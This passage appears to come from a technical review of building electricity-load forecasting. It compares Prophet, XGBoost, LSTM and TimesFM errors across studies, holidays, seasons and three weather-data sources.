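Prophet's results also differ between the two studies. On workdays, MAE was nearly the same in both for XGBoost (22.5 and 22.9) and the LSTM (29.2 and 30.3), but Prophet's rose from 17.8 in the earlier study to 23.2 in the later one, erasing its lead over XGBoost. The test days differ, and the settings may too. Different inputs could also explain the change, since the dataset assembled for the earlier study contains same-day people counts, which Vasulkar and colleagues removed. Some difference in set-up raised Prophet's error by 30 percent on the same building, which is more than the gap between Prophet and TimesFM in the later test.

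Leaving out closures and testing only on workdays would also have hidden Prophet's main weakness in the later study and made the covariates in TimesFM look purely harmful.

### A longer run with TimesFM alone

Because TimesFM needs no fitting, Vasulkar and colleagues could also run it with covariates over 566 days, starting with only a week of history. They had chosen its settings on data from the end of that period, so they treat the results as exploratory. TimesFM's MAE was 16.60, compared with 29.16 for the weekly seasonal naive forecast. Its MAE was 9.9 in summer and 20.2 in winter, so the 57 test days came from a difficult part of the year.

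TimesFM improved most on the naive forecast on holidays, with 56 percent less error on the 115 holidays, compared with 40 percent less on workdays and 29 percent less at weekends. The holiday MAE was 17.89, well below the 24.76 on the 11 holidays of the main test, which suggests that those 11 were harder than usual. There was no matching run without covariates on the longer record, so it is unclear how much of the holiday advantage came from them.

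TimesFM's worst month was April 2023, when its MAE was 27.1, only 15 percent below the naive forecast's. Easter and King's Day, the Dutch national holiday, both fall in that month. TimesFM then had seven to eight months of history, so its input contained no earlier spring. This may explain the poor result, but the records end a day before Easter 2024, so they can't be used to test whether TimesFM would have forecast a second Easter better.

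### Three sources of weather

All the models with covariates received the weather that a station measured on the day being forecast. To see whether this mattered, Vasulkar and colleagues reran TimesFM with the seven weather columns from two other sources, the ERA5 reanalysis and archived forecasts from the European weather model IFS. They kept everything else fixed.

| Weather source | MAE, all days | MAE, holidays |
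|---|---|---|
| Station observations | 19.97 | 24.74 |
| ERA5 reanalysis | 19.97 | 24.97 |
| Archived IFS forecasts | 20.14 | 25.29 |

The archived forecasts raised the MAE by 0.17 kWh, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.33. This increase is very small, but it puts TimesFM with covariates slightly behind the version without them, at 20.01.

This looks much more reassuring than the noise experiments of Kaljevic and colleagues, but those experiments changed only the future values. Here the archived forecasts also replaced the observations in the history, so TimesFM could infer from a year of examples how closely electricity use followed the predicted weather. The horizon was also only one day, and weather forecasts are most accurate at short range.

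The test doesn't show how much weather contributes, because all three runs included it. It also doesn't cover XGBoost or Prophet, whose scores are still based on observed weather. XGBoost gets all its information from the 30 columns, so it could be more sensitive to errors in the seven weather columns than TimesFM, which does just as well with past electricity use alone.
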